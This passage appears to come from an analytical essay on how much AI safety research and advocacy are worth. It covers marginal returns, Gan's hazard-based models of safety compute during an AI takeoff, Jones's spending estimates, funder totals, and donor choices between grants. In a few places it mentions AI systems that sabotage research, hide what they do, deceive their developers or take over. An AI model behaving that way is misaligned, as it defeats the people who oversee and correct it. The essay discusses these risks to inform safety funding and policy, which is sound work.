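The person who made the calculation accepted this and added a correction. It assumes that each newcomer adds a little less than the one before, with the decline following an exponential curve, and it sets the speed of the decline by asking how well a field half the size would do. For a field of 1,000 people with a 10% chance of success, this gives:

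| Chance of success with 500 people | What one more person adds to a field of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 5.5% | 0.008 points |
| 7% | 0.004 points |
| 9% | 0.0005 points |

So the correction could be trivial or could remove 95% of the value, depending on a question that nobody can answer with any precision. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of the field's total work removes a fixed share of the risk, and suggested 5% to 10%. Adding one person's work to that of 1,000 others would then remove between 0.007% and 0.015% of the remaining risk, which is close to the original estimate. The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on whether returns fall exponentially or logarithmically.

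Returns could also increase over some range. Another commenter pointed out that someone might consider one researcher a hundred times better than everyone else without expecting them to solve alignment alone, but think a whole organisation might succeed. In that case, the people who complete the organisation would contribute more than average.

A third commenter expected most of the impact to come from a handful of people. If ten researchers out of 1,000 produce 90% of the results, a typical researcher produces about a tenth of the average. Someone replied that people who don't know where they will rank should still use the average, because they have a small chance of being one of the ten. That is correct, though most people learn something about their ability before they commit to a career.

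None of these corrections changes the 10% itself, which is a guess about the whole field. If the true figure is 1%, a career is worth a tenth as much, no matter how carefully someone divides the figure.

### From known failures to the final outcome

The experiments on automated researchers may do little to improve that guess, because they covered only well-characterized failures. The paper's title includes that limit, but the version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. New or very rare failures don't have benchmarks, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days. Each experiment would then take far longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

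*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, raises the same concern as Demski about convincing but wrong work, and applies it to research with no clear measure of success. Even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, people and other AI systems may both miss critical errors in their work. This is worse than knowingly failing to find a solution, because developers who know they have failed can still decide to stop.

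The required improvement may also be much larger than any in the experiments. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that companies would need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Closing 85% of a gap makes a failure about seven times rarer. Making it a million times rarer would take more than seven successive improvements, each closing 85% of the remaining gap. This comparison is only rough, because failing a benchmark isn't the same as causing a catastrophe.

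Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will have many more possible actions, including ways to hide what it does. Improvements measured before that point might not carry over.

The value of fixing known failures depends on how much of the risk comes from failures of that kind, which nobody has measured. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and researchers eliminate 80% of the danger from every failure that has a benchmark. The risk falls to 12% if these failures account for half of it, but only to 19.2% if they account for a twentieth.

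## Economic models of how much safety research to buy

Economists can assume a figure for how far safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, then work out how much research is worth buying and who should give something up for it. They can't measure that figure any better than AI researchers can.

In two papers dated November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much safety research to do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about whether the compute for extra safety research should come from an AI company's customers or its capability researchers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about whether a government can promise to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan is the sole author of both papers and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. Gan presents the numbers as scenarios rather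 than estimates.

### How Gan's model works

The model follows one AI company through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At what Gan calls full speed, the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

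In this model, compute doubles every six months. Given the same compute, the AI at the end of the takeoff does capability research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so halving capability research's share of compute slows it by about 30%. Growing compute makes up for part of that slowdown, and the takeoff ends 4.1 months later than it otherwise would.

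Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down the *hazard*, the chance per month that humanity loses control of AI, given that it hasn't yet:

hazard = (risk per month + risk per step × speed) × e^(−S)

The monthly risk comes from having an AI of a given capability in the world, because each extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The risk per step comes from training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. If the company slows down, it spends longer at each level of capability and so accumulates more monthly risk, but it still takes the same steps. At full speed, each kind of risk makes up half of the total.

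Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard, whatever S was before. In the toy model of two thresholds, by contrast, alignment research changes nothing until there is enough of it.

Summing the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

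Extra safety compute has strongly diminishing returns in the model. Half of the usual learning comes from studying the AI the company has already released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Doubling safety compute therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, and putting all of the company's compute into safety doesn't quite triple it.

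### Where the figure for safety productivity comes from

*Safety productivity* is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan writes that nobody has measured it. The figure in both papers comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI development.

In that example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40% and the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

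Gan uses them to estimate the productivity of safety research by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and compute stays fixed. This is Gan's own modelling choice, since the AI Futures Project did not claim that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which halves it about every eight months. After twelve months, 36% of the later hazard, or 0.493, remains. The pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

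The same calculation shows how much depends on this figure:

| Safety productivity | Later hazard left after the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As Gan infers it | 36% | 40% |
| Half of that | 60% | 57% |
| A tenth | 90% | 72% |
| Zero | 100% | 76% |

The last result is slightly worse than no pause, because the world spends an extra year with a dangerous AI and learns nothing.

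Gan's figure probably credits research with too much. The AI Futures Project expects its regime to provide time and also to give companies reasons to withdraw an AI that they catch misbehaving, choose safer but more expensive designs, and spend more on monitoring. If those measures account for part of the fall in risk from 75% to 40%, research accounts for less of it. When Gan assumes that the pause lowers the risk only to 50%, the inferred productivity falls by 30%.

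### What extra safety compute buys

In the main scenario, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50%. Gan compares several ways of spending what the customers give up:

| Safety research's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
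| 25.8% for the first year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three plans. Spending early works better because the knowledge then protects more of what follows. Customers also lose less from spending when compute is scarce and the AI is still relatively weak. A single change after a year provides most of the benefit.

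These large effects come from large additions. Starting from the constant 14.8%, moving one more percentage point of compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 points. But one percent of a leading company's compute is far more than a typical grant could buy.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan lowers it to 14%. The plan cuts cumulative hazard by slightly less than half in both cases, from 0.288 to 0.148 when the initial chance is 25% and from 1.386 to 0.714 when it is 75%, even though the chance of catastrophe falls by fewer percentage points in the 25% case.

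Halving cumulative hazard turns the chance of survival into its square root. A 25% chance of survival becomes 50%, and a 1% chance becomes 10%. The following table applies Gan's best customer-funded plan to different starting risks. The last column shows the results if the plan instead added 1.53 bits to the log odds of survival at every starting risk, which is the amount it adds when the risk is 75%.

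| Risk at full speed | Risk with Gan's plan | Reduction | Risk after an equal step in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points | 1.8% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 points | 10.4% |
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 points | 51.0% |
| 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 points | 75.8% |
| 99% | 90.7% | 8.3 points | 97.2% |

Gan's results stop at a starting risk of 90%, so the last row is an extension that uses the same proportional cut at 99%. The plan removes the most percentage points when the starting risk is about 75%, which happens to be the figure in the main scenario.

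A pessimist who puts the risk at 99% gains only about a third as much as someone who puts it at 75%, but that is still more than four times what an equal step in log odds would give. The gain is larger in Gan's model because people have to survive a series of dangerous months, and safety knowledge makes every later month safer. On the success curve, survival depends on a single test, which a pessimist thinks people are far from passing.

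Hazard is the better description if the danger comes from many separate accidents and escapes, each of which better monitoring or training might prevent. If alignment has one central problem that people either solve or don't, as Wentworth thinks, then half a solution may not halve the hazard. The model can't be used to refute the futility argument, because it assumes that every bit of safety knowledge helps.

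### Whether to spend early

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI down late in the takeoff. It objects to fixed limits on research compute because most of the delay they cause comes while AI is still relatively weak. It argues that extra time is worth more later, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment.

In Gan's main scenario, improvements in AI make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute, but a month of safety research achieves no more at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning. Anyone who shares Leike's or Carlsmith's hope that AI will do much of the alignment research should find this scenario too pessimistic.

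Gan tests the assumption with a 12-month pause in which the compute from capability research goes to safety:

| Safety productivity over the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | All | 0 |
| Triples | All | 0 |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 |

Even in the last case, waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from starting at once. The best plan would shift compute from customers towards safety during the takeoff only if safety research became more than three times as productive, and perhaps not even then. The tests stop at a tripling, well short of the tenfold gain that capability research gets.

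### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the constant 14.8% safety share, a unit of compute moved to safety from capability research therefore removes 25% more hazard than a unit moved from customers. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 when it comes from customers.

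But customers also lose something when research slows down. Better AI reaches them later, and so does the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research and can use it to serve them. Gan finds that the comparison depends on how much of the company's compute customers can use at that point:

- If they can use all of it except safety research's 5%, delay costs them a lot. Each unit of lost service removes 0.084 of hazard when the compute comes directly from customers, and 0.062 when it comes from capability research.
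- If they can use only their original 45%, delay costs them much less. Capability research is then the cheaper source, because taking compute from it removes 0.111 of hazard per unit of lost service.

The two sources cost the same when customers can use 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff. At this level of sacrifice, the choice between them hardly changes the final risk. Even if customers can use at most 45%, a plan that also cuts capability research lowers the risk only from 51.0% to 50.1%.

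Where the safety compute comes from matters more when society is willing to give up more. Suppose customers lose 69% of their services during the takeoff. If all the extra safety compute comes directly from them, the lowest risk Gan finds is 30%. Cutting capability research as well lowers it to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers can't use the extra compute after the takeoff. With losses this large, customers have so little compute left that taking more would hurt them badly.

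Capability research is also the better source of compute for safety research if it starts with more than 64% of the compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favor taking the compute from capability research, but the 73% also includes free users, the company's own use of its AI and some safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

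If safety research is very unproductive, slowing capability research gives safety researchers time that they can't use well. So when customers give up only 11.5% of their services, the compute for safety research should come from them if productivity is below about 14% of the inferred figure, even if they can't use any more compute after the takeoff. But at a tenth of the inferred productivity, capability research becomes the better source once customers have given up 69% of their services, however much compute they can use later.

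A regulator doesn't need to know safety productivity precisely to divide up the compute. Gan tests ten versions of how safety research might work, in which productivity varies but never comes close to zero. In each, a single fixed plan keeps the risk within 0.15 points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve by choosing the best plan from the same list. Not knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities makes a bigger difference, up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. A regulator who knew that it did would give more compute to safety research, since the extra capability partly makes up for the services customers lose.

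### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator who wants to promise a particular level of safety does need to know how productive safety research is. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 per month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies, and to delay no milestone in AI capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

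Without any safety knowledge, the AI at the end of the takeoff would have a hazard of 2.82 per month, counting only the risk of having it in the world. That is 57 times the ceiling, and the calculation goes as follows:

- Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all compute in safety research and the inferred productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.
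- The 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus 12 months of delay allow 30 months.
- If safety research were less than 57% as productive (17.2 divided by 30), even 30 months would be too short.

If productivity is below 57% of the inferred value, no plan can satisfy both promises. Above 57%, it still isn't obvious that any plan can, because a company that puts everything into safety never finishes developing its AI.

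Gan describes a plan that needs at least 69% of the inferred productivity. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 69% of the inferred productivity and 2% at the full figure. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

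Under the plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months. This loses only 13% of the total value of services over five years, because the company serves far more later. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan infers, another version of the plan would lose 4.1% of that value and leave a risk of 8%. Good evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable even if it showed only that productivity isn't very low.

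Keeping the hazard under the ceiling is not enough to make a takeoff safer, since thirty months exactly at the ceiling would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than in the full-speed takeoff. Gan's plans are much safer because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

### If safety research achieves almost nothing

When safety productivity is zero, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the risk. Slowing capability research in that case usually raises the risk, because the world spends longer with dangerous AI without making it any safer.

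The AI Futures Project proposes requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Gan's version leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research and delays the end of the takeoff by a year. With zero productivity and a starting risk of 75%, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal would let companies use only older AI for their research. Gan's version raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 points, because it slows the takeoff most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

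A year's pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability. Gan's calculation of safety productivity excluded this effect by holding compute constant.

These results are awkward for anyone who accepts the futility argument because they think safety research doesn't work. If it doesn't, a little more capability research would slightly lower the risk in Gan's model, by shortening the time people spend with AI they can't control. With a constant 14.8% safety share, this holds only while safety research has less than about a sixth of its inferred productivity. Above that, more capability research would raise the risk, because the time lost to faster progress would have been worth more than the danger avoided.

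Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) study the speed of technology in general. According to Gan, they show that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. They treat technology as a single thing that advances faster or slower, whereas the company in Gan's model can also choose between capability and safety. If safety research achieves nothing, that choice no longer helps, and the company's main remaining decision is how fast to develop.

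Much of this depends on two assumptions. One is that the risk from each step doesn't depend on how quickly people take it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the possibility that moving twice as fast more than doubles the hazard from new steps. Hurrying after a pause could then add risk, which seems likely if developers test each AI less carefully when rushed.

The other assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. That is hard to believe if safety research has achieved nothing by then. If the danger continues, finishing the takeoff sooner only brings forward the most dangerous period. In one of Gan's tests with continuing danger, the customer-funded plan leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, even though safety research works as well as in the main scenario. So zero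 productivity is a good reason to doubt that slowing down helps by itself, but it doesn't make a good case for speeding up.

### Firms that choose between speed and safety

In Gan's model, the company follows whatever plan the regulator sets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) instead model a race in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, their model also covers the choice a central planner would make. It has no customers whose compute could be diverted to safety, so firms can put more into safety only by slowing down.

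An invented example shows why a firm and a planner might disagree. Suppose a firm can move some of its budget from speed to safety, which lowers its chance of winning the race by one percentage point and the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a point. The firm gains only if avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than ten times as much to it as winning. If safety research were a tenth as productive, avoiding a catastrophe would have to be worth more than a hundred times as much. A planner who counted everyone's lives would probably still accept the trade, but a firm might not.

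If safety research has zero productivity, the disagreement disappears, because neither side has any reason to give up speed for it. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from the firm's choice about whether the research works. A firm that spends almost nothing on safety might think the research is useless, or that it is useful mainly to other people.

### How much a whole country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid dying. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year.

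Jones's March 2025 draft compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

The 5% figure is the value of removing the whole risk, and Jones notes that the right amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is. If spending removed only a fifth of the risk, the same calculation would justify at most 1% of GDP a year. If it removed a hundredth, the limit would be 0.05%, or about $15 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If it removed none, the right amount would be zero, however large the risk.

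Jones's full model can give a higher figure than this simple sum. According to Klement's *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, Jones usually assumes that spending can halve the risk. If spending can lower it by only 20%, the best amount is still 5.9% of GDP a year. But even a 20% reduction would be a very large achievement for a field that can't yet show how much, if at all, it has changed the risk.

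These are also figures for a whole programme, and a programme can be worth its total cost even if its last billion dollars achieve nothing. Jones's value of a life gives a separate test for a small addition. With about 340 million Americans, spending $1 million is worthwhile for the United States if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least:

$1 million / (340 million people × $10 million) = about 1 in 3.4 billion

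Tarsney's highest estimate for $1 million, a 1 in 10 million change in probability, passes this test easily, but his lower bound of 1 in 50 trillion fails it by a factor of about 15,000. A donor faces a much harder test, since a malaria charity can save a life for far less than $10 million.

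## Choosing what to fund

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026 for people who give or apply for grants, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Five of the largest are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
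| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders on the list, the totals are roughly $550 million and $1.8 billion. Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced only $130 million in grants. The totals also count some money twice because funders give to one another.

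Only part of this money pays for alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic also funds work on misuse and the welfare of AI systems. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that AI's growing prominence hasn't yet brought in much money from people new to the cause.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work, which includes security and jailbreaks as well as alignment, and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. In 2022 there were 300 and 100. At least 135 of the 1,100 are at government bodies (75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Another 79 are at organisations that mainly do advocacy.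 These figures are really counts of people at safety organisations, and one academic commented that they miss many researchers who work on safety elsewhere.

Companies publish much less about their spending. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If everything else went to capabilities, capabilities research used about 16 times as much compute as safety research. This estimate covers only one week at one company, and a company that cares less about safety would have a higher ratio.

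Estimates for the whole world are much more lopsided. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) put investment in capabilities at about 100 times investment in alignment. A 2024 post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, gave a guess of $300 billion a year for US spending on AI and $100 million to $200 million for AI safety funding, a ratio of at least 1,500. Much of the $300 billion went to data centres, which also serve customers. So does the compute in Anthropic's $500 billion of deals, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses as part of a critic's list.

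The 2023 ratio of 300 to 1 compared numbers of researchers, so none of these figures is an update of it. Judging whether a paper does more good than harm requires the ratio of alignment research to other AI research, and Anthropic's 6% is the closest figure here.

### The case for advocacy

Dickens would rather fund people who campaign to slow AI down than people who do technical research. He gives three main reasons in his 2025 review of the field for Rethink Priorities.

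One reason to fund advocacy is that it is more neglected than research. Dickens points out that AI companies already pay for a lot of safety research, and that several large funders, including the UK government, invite proposals for more. According to the review's summary, funding for getting safety measures adopted is less than 10% of research funding. Even within policy work, a LinkedIn search found three times as many researchers as advocates. PauseAI, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns, had a projected budget of $440,000 for 2025 and a staff of three, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Coefficient Giving gave about 900 times that amount to AI safety that year.

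If returns are logarithmic and doubling the funding of either of two fields would do equal good, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the money. The second condition is the weaker assumption, since a field can be small because it doesn't achieve much.

Dickens's next reason is that research pays off slowly, and he cites forecasts that give a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years. Finally, he thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, while regulation is popular with the American public and has come close to passing. California's legislature approved a safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

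In 2024, Dickens also built a rough model of the choice. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Since both guesses could be wrong by a large factor, he doesn't accept the strict form of the futility argument, that another dollar is worthless. With his inputs, a donation to policy work was about three times as cost-effective as one to technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio to over 1,000. Research came out ahead if the world had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government intervention.

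A donor can't learn much from a result that can range from below 1 to above 1,000, except that it depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is. Dickens had also decided to fund policy before he built the model, and wrote that he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that decision.

He isn't hopeful about advocacy either. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he agrees with critics that a pause probably won't happen. He calls the campaign for one the "least-bad plan" and admits he has no strong argument for this.

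### Reasons to disagree with Dickens

People who think alignment is more tractable, such as Leike, can accept Dickens's reasoning and still fund research, because they would put different numbers into his model. Others doubt that a campaign for a pause would succeed, or think it could do harm.

The governments that would have to agree to a pause have shown little interest in one. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helps China. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI down, China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, a campaign that fails to get a pause can still get a weaker law that delays dangerous AI by a few months.

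The possibility of harm is more serious. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* argued that donations to PauseAI US do more harm than good. The commenter worried that when campaigners confidently make false claims about cybersecurity, people who know the subject stop trusting them and dismiss everything else they hear about AI risk. A law could also slow careful developers without affecting reckless ones.

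Dickens agrees that much past advocacy backfired because telling people AI was important encouraged them to build it. He thinks campaigners can avoid this by talking about the danger instead. He also reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. But that research looked at nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence about small ones like PauseAI's.

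Advocacy may also be less neglected than it was when Dickens wrote his review. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee had gone a quarter without a new donation, while committees that support AI safety had become a major source of election money. Election spending doesn't pay for protests or drafting laws, so this doesn't show that PauseAI has enough money.

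Donors don't always have to choose between the two kinds of work, because the two draw partly on different money. A commenter under *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* made a similar point about governments, which don't pay for regulation out of a research budget. Most of Dickens's charitable money is in a fund that can't legally support political groups. The law also limits some political donations, and someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told him that its best opportunities depend on small donors for this reason. A foundation with a billion dollars can't take their place. But a tax-deductible dollar could go to either a research institute or PauseAI US, so donors do have to choose where much of the money goes.

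### A choice between two grants

A small example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there are three possible worlds:

- In the *easy* world, AI turns out safe whatever donors do.
- In the *middling* world, which has probability *m*, both alignment research and extra time help.
- In the *hard* world, which has probability *h*, no affordable amount of alignment research helps, but a delay might.

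An alignment grant adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome in the middling world and nothing elsewhere. The same money spent on advocacy adds 0.01 points in both the middling world and the hard one. The expected gains are:

alignment grant = 0.02 × m

advocacy grant = 0.01 × (m + h)

The alignment grant is better exactly when *m* is larger than *h*.

| Middling (m) | Hard (h) | Alignment grant | Advocacy grant |
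| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 0.008 points | 0.005 points |
| 30% | 30% | 0.006 points | 0.006 points |
| 10% | 40% | 0.002 points | 0.005 points |

The first and last rows both leave a 50% chance that the world is easy. If AI goes wrong by default in the other two worlds, a donor in either row would put the chance of doom at about 50%, as Dickens did in 2025. The two donors should still fund different things, because they disagree about how much of the danger comes from a world in which research could still work.

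Now suppose that advocacy has a chance *b* of backfiring, in which case it lowers the chance of a safe outcome by as much as it would otherwise have raised it. Its expected gain falls to 0.01 × (1 − 2b) × (m + h), and the alignment grant is better when:

m / h > (1 − 2b) / (1 + 2b)

With a 20% chance of backfiring, *m* only has to be larger than 43% of *h*. At 50%, advocacy is worth nothing on average.

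Advocacy could also do harm in the easy world, for example if a law put a less careful developer in the lead. Suppose that *m* is 25% and *h* is 35%, so that the expected gain is 0.006 points from advocacy and 0.005 from research. If advocacy also lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 0.005 points in the easy world, which has a probability of 40%, its expected gain drops to 0.004 points and research is better.

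Side effects of research push the other way. Suppose the alignment grant also speeds up capabilities, which costs *s* points in both the middling and the hard world. It is then the better choice only when:

m / h > (0.01 + s) / (0.01 − s)

If *s* is 0.002, the research grant beats advocacy only when *m* is at least one and a half times *h*. If *s* is 0.005, *m* has to be at least three times *h*, and the grant does more harm than good when *m* is less than a third of *h*. Once *s* reaches 0.01, half of what the grant adds in the middling world, the grant can't beat advocacy at all. But if *s* is 0.002 and advocacy has a 20% chance of backfiring, research is better when *m* is more than two thirds of *h*. So a donor who considers only the grant's side effect, or only the chance that advocacy backfires, could easily make the wrong choice.

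### What companies would pay for anyway

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on jailbreaks, prompt injection and other failures that customers notice, because customers won't pay for models that fail to follow instructions or resist attacks. A grant for such work may only pay for something that a company was going to do anyway.

Let *q* be the chance that a company would have produced the same result at the same time. The alignment grant in the example is then worth 0.02 × (1 − q) × m, and it is better than advocacy only when:

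m × (1 − 2q) > h

If *q* is 25%, research is better than advocacy only if *m* is more than twice *h*. If *q* is 50% or more, advocacy is at least as good, however promising the research is. This is largely why Dickens treats spending by companies as an argument against adding to it.

A grant can add to safety research even when it replaces money a company would have spent. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for research, and the company would otherwise have spent $800,000 on the same work. The company now has $800,000 to spend on something else. If half of that goes to other safety research, the grant has added $600,000 of safety research in total.

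If the company instead puts all $800,000 into capabilities, the grant buys $200,000 of safety research and $800,000 of capabilities research. If the world does 16 units of capabilities research for each unit of safety research, as Anthropic's 6% suggests, the extra capabilities research cancels $50,000 of the safety research. That leaves a net gain of $150,000 of safety research, or 15% of what the grant cost.

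If the company would have done the work later, the grant is worth only the time it saves.

Donors can avoid most of this by paying for work that companies have little reason to do, such as theory. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 people, of whom 12 work at active organisations in its categories for theoretical research and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners). The count probably misses some academics in these areas, but unless it misses a lot of them, their share of the total is still small.

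Independent testing is another candidate for funding. A company can test its own models, but outsiders have less reason to believe the results, and the company has little incentive to look for evidence that would stop it from selling a product. It also has little incentive to research failures that nobody has seen in a commercial model yet.

A company may ignore a line of research because it doesn't work, so a lack of company interest isn't enough reason for donors to fund it. In the example, a grant that companies would never duplicate is still worthless in the hard world.

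### Paying to learn how hard alignment is

If the best choice depends on whether the world is middling or hard, it may make sense to find out which it is first. One proposal is to estimate the *alignment tax*, the time humanity would need to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the time it will take on its present course. If AGI is ten years away, a ratio of 1.1 means safety requires one more year, and a ratio of 2 means ten more. The proposer thought that leading companies acted as if the ratio were between 1.1 and 1.5, while many researchers at places like MIRI thought it was probably 2 or more.

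The example gives a rough idea of what an answer would be worth. Suppose that *m* and *h* are both 30%, so that either grant adds 0.006 points. A donor who knew which world they were in would fund alignment in the middling world and advocacy in the hard one. The expected gain would then be:

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.009 points

That is 50% more for the same money, so the donor should be willing to spend up to a third of their budget to find out.

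A real study would be less reliable. If it correctly distinguished the middling world from the hard one 70% of the time, the expected gain would be 0.0072 points per grant, which justifies spending up to a sixth of the budget on it. But a study is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does, so the same study would be useless to a donor who puts *m* at 20% and *h* at 50%. Even if it indicated the middling world, this donor would still think the hard one slightly more likely and would still fund advocacy.

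Evidence about how hard alignment is may mainly benefit people other than the donor. Good evidence that it is very hard could persuade companies and governments to slow down, which would be worth far more than a better choice of grants. Evidence that it is easy would free alignment funding for other problems. Governments have started to pay for some of this work. According to Hashim and Irwin, the US government's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks at its first meeting, in October 2026, including the risk that people can't control AI models.

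It isn't clear that anyone can reliably determine in time how hard alignment is. The proposal assumes that this would be easier than solving alignment, and suggests building small systems that show the failures pessimists expect, such as deceiving their developers. A commenter doubted that solving easy problems and measuring the rate of progress would help much, because the solutions might not carry over to powerful systems. A commenter under *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* suggested the cheaper approach of systematically examining why leading experts disagree. This wouldn't settle how hard alignment is, but it might show which experiments would settle it.

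### Whether only large programmes are worth funding

Someone who thinks one more grant achieves almost nothing would be right to fund only a huge programme if alignment required one large effort that couldn't be split up, such as an experiment on a very expensive model.

The 2024 post on funding and regulation asks for a large programme but doesn't dismiss small grants. It assumes, as a "spherical cow approximation", that progress on alignment is proportional to the time available and to the square root of the number of trained experts:

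progress ∝ time × √experts

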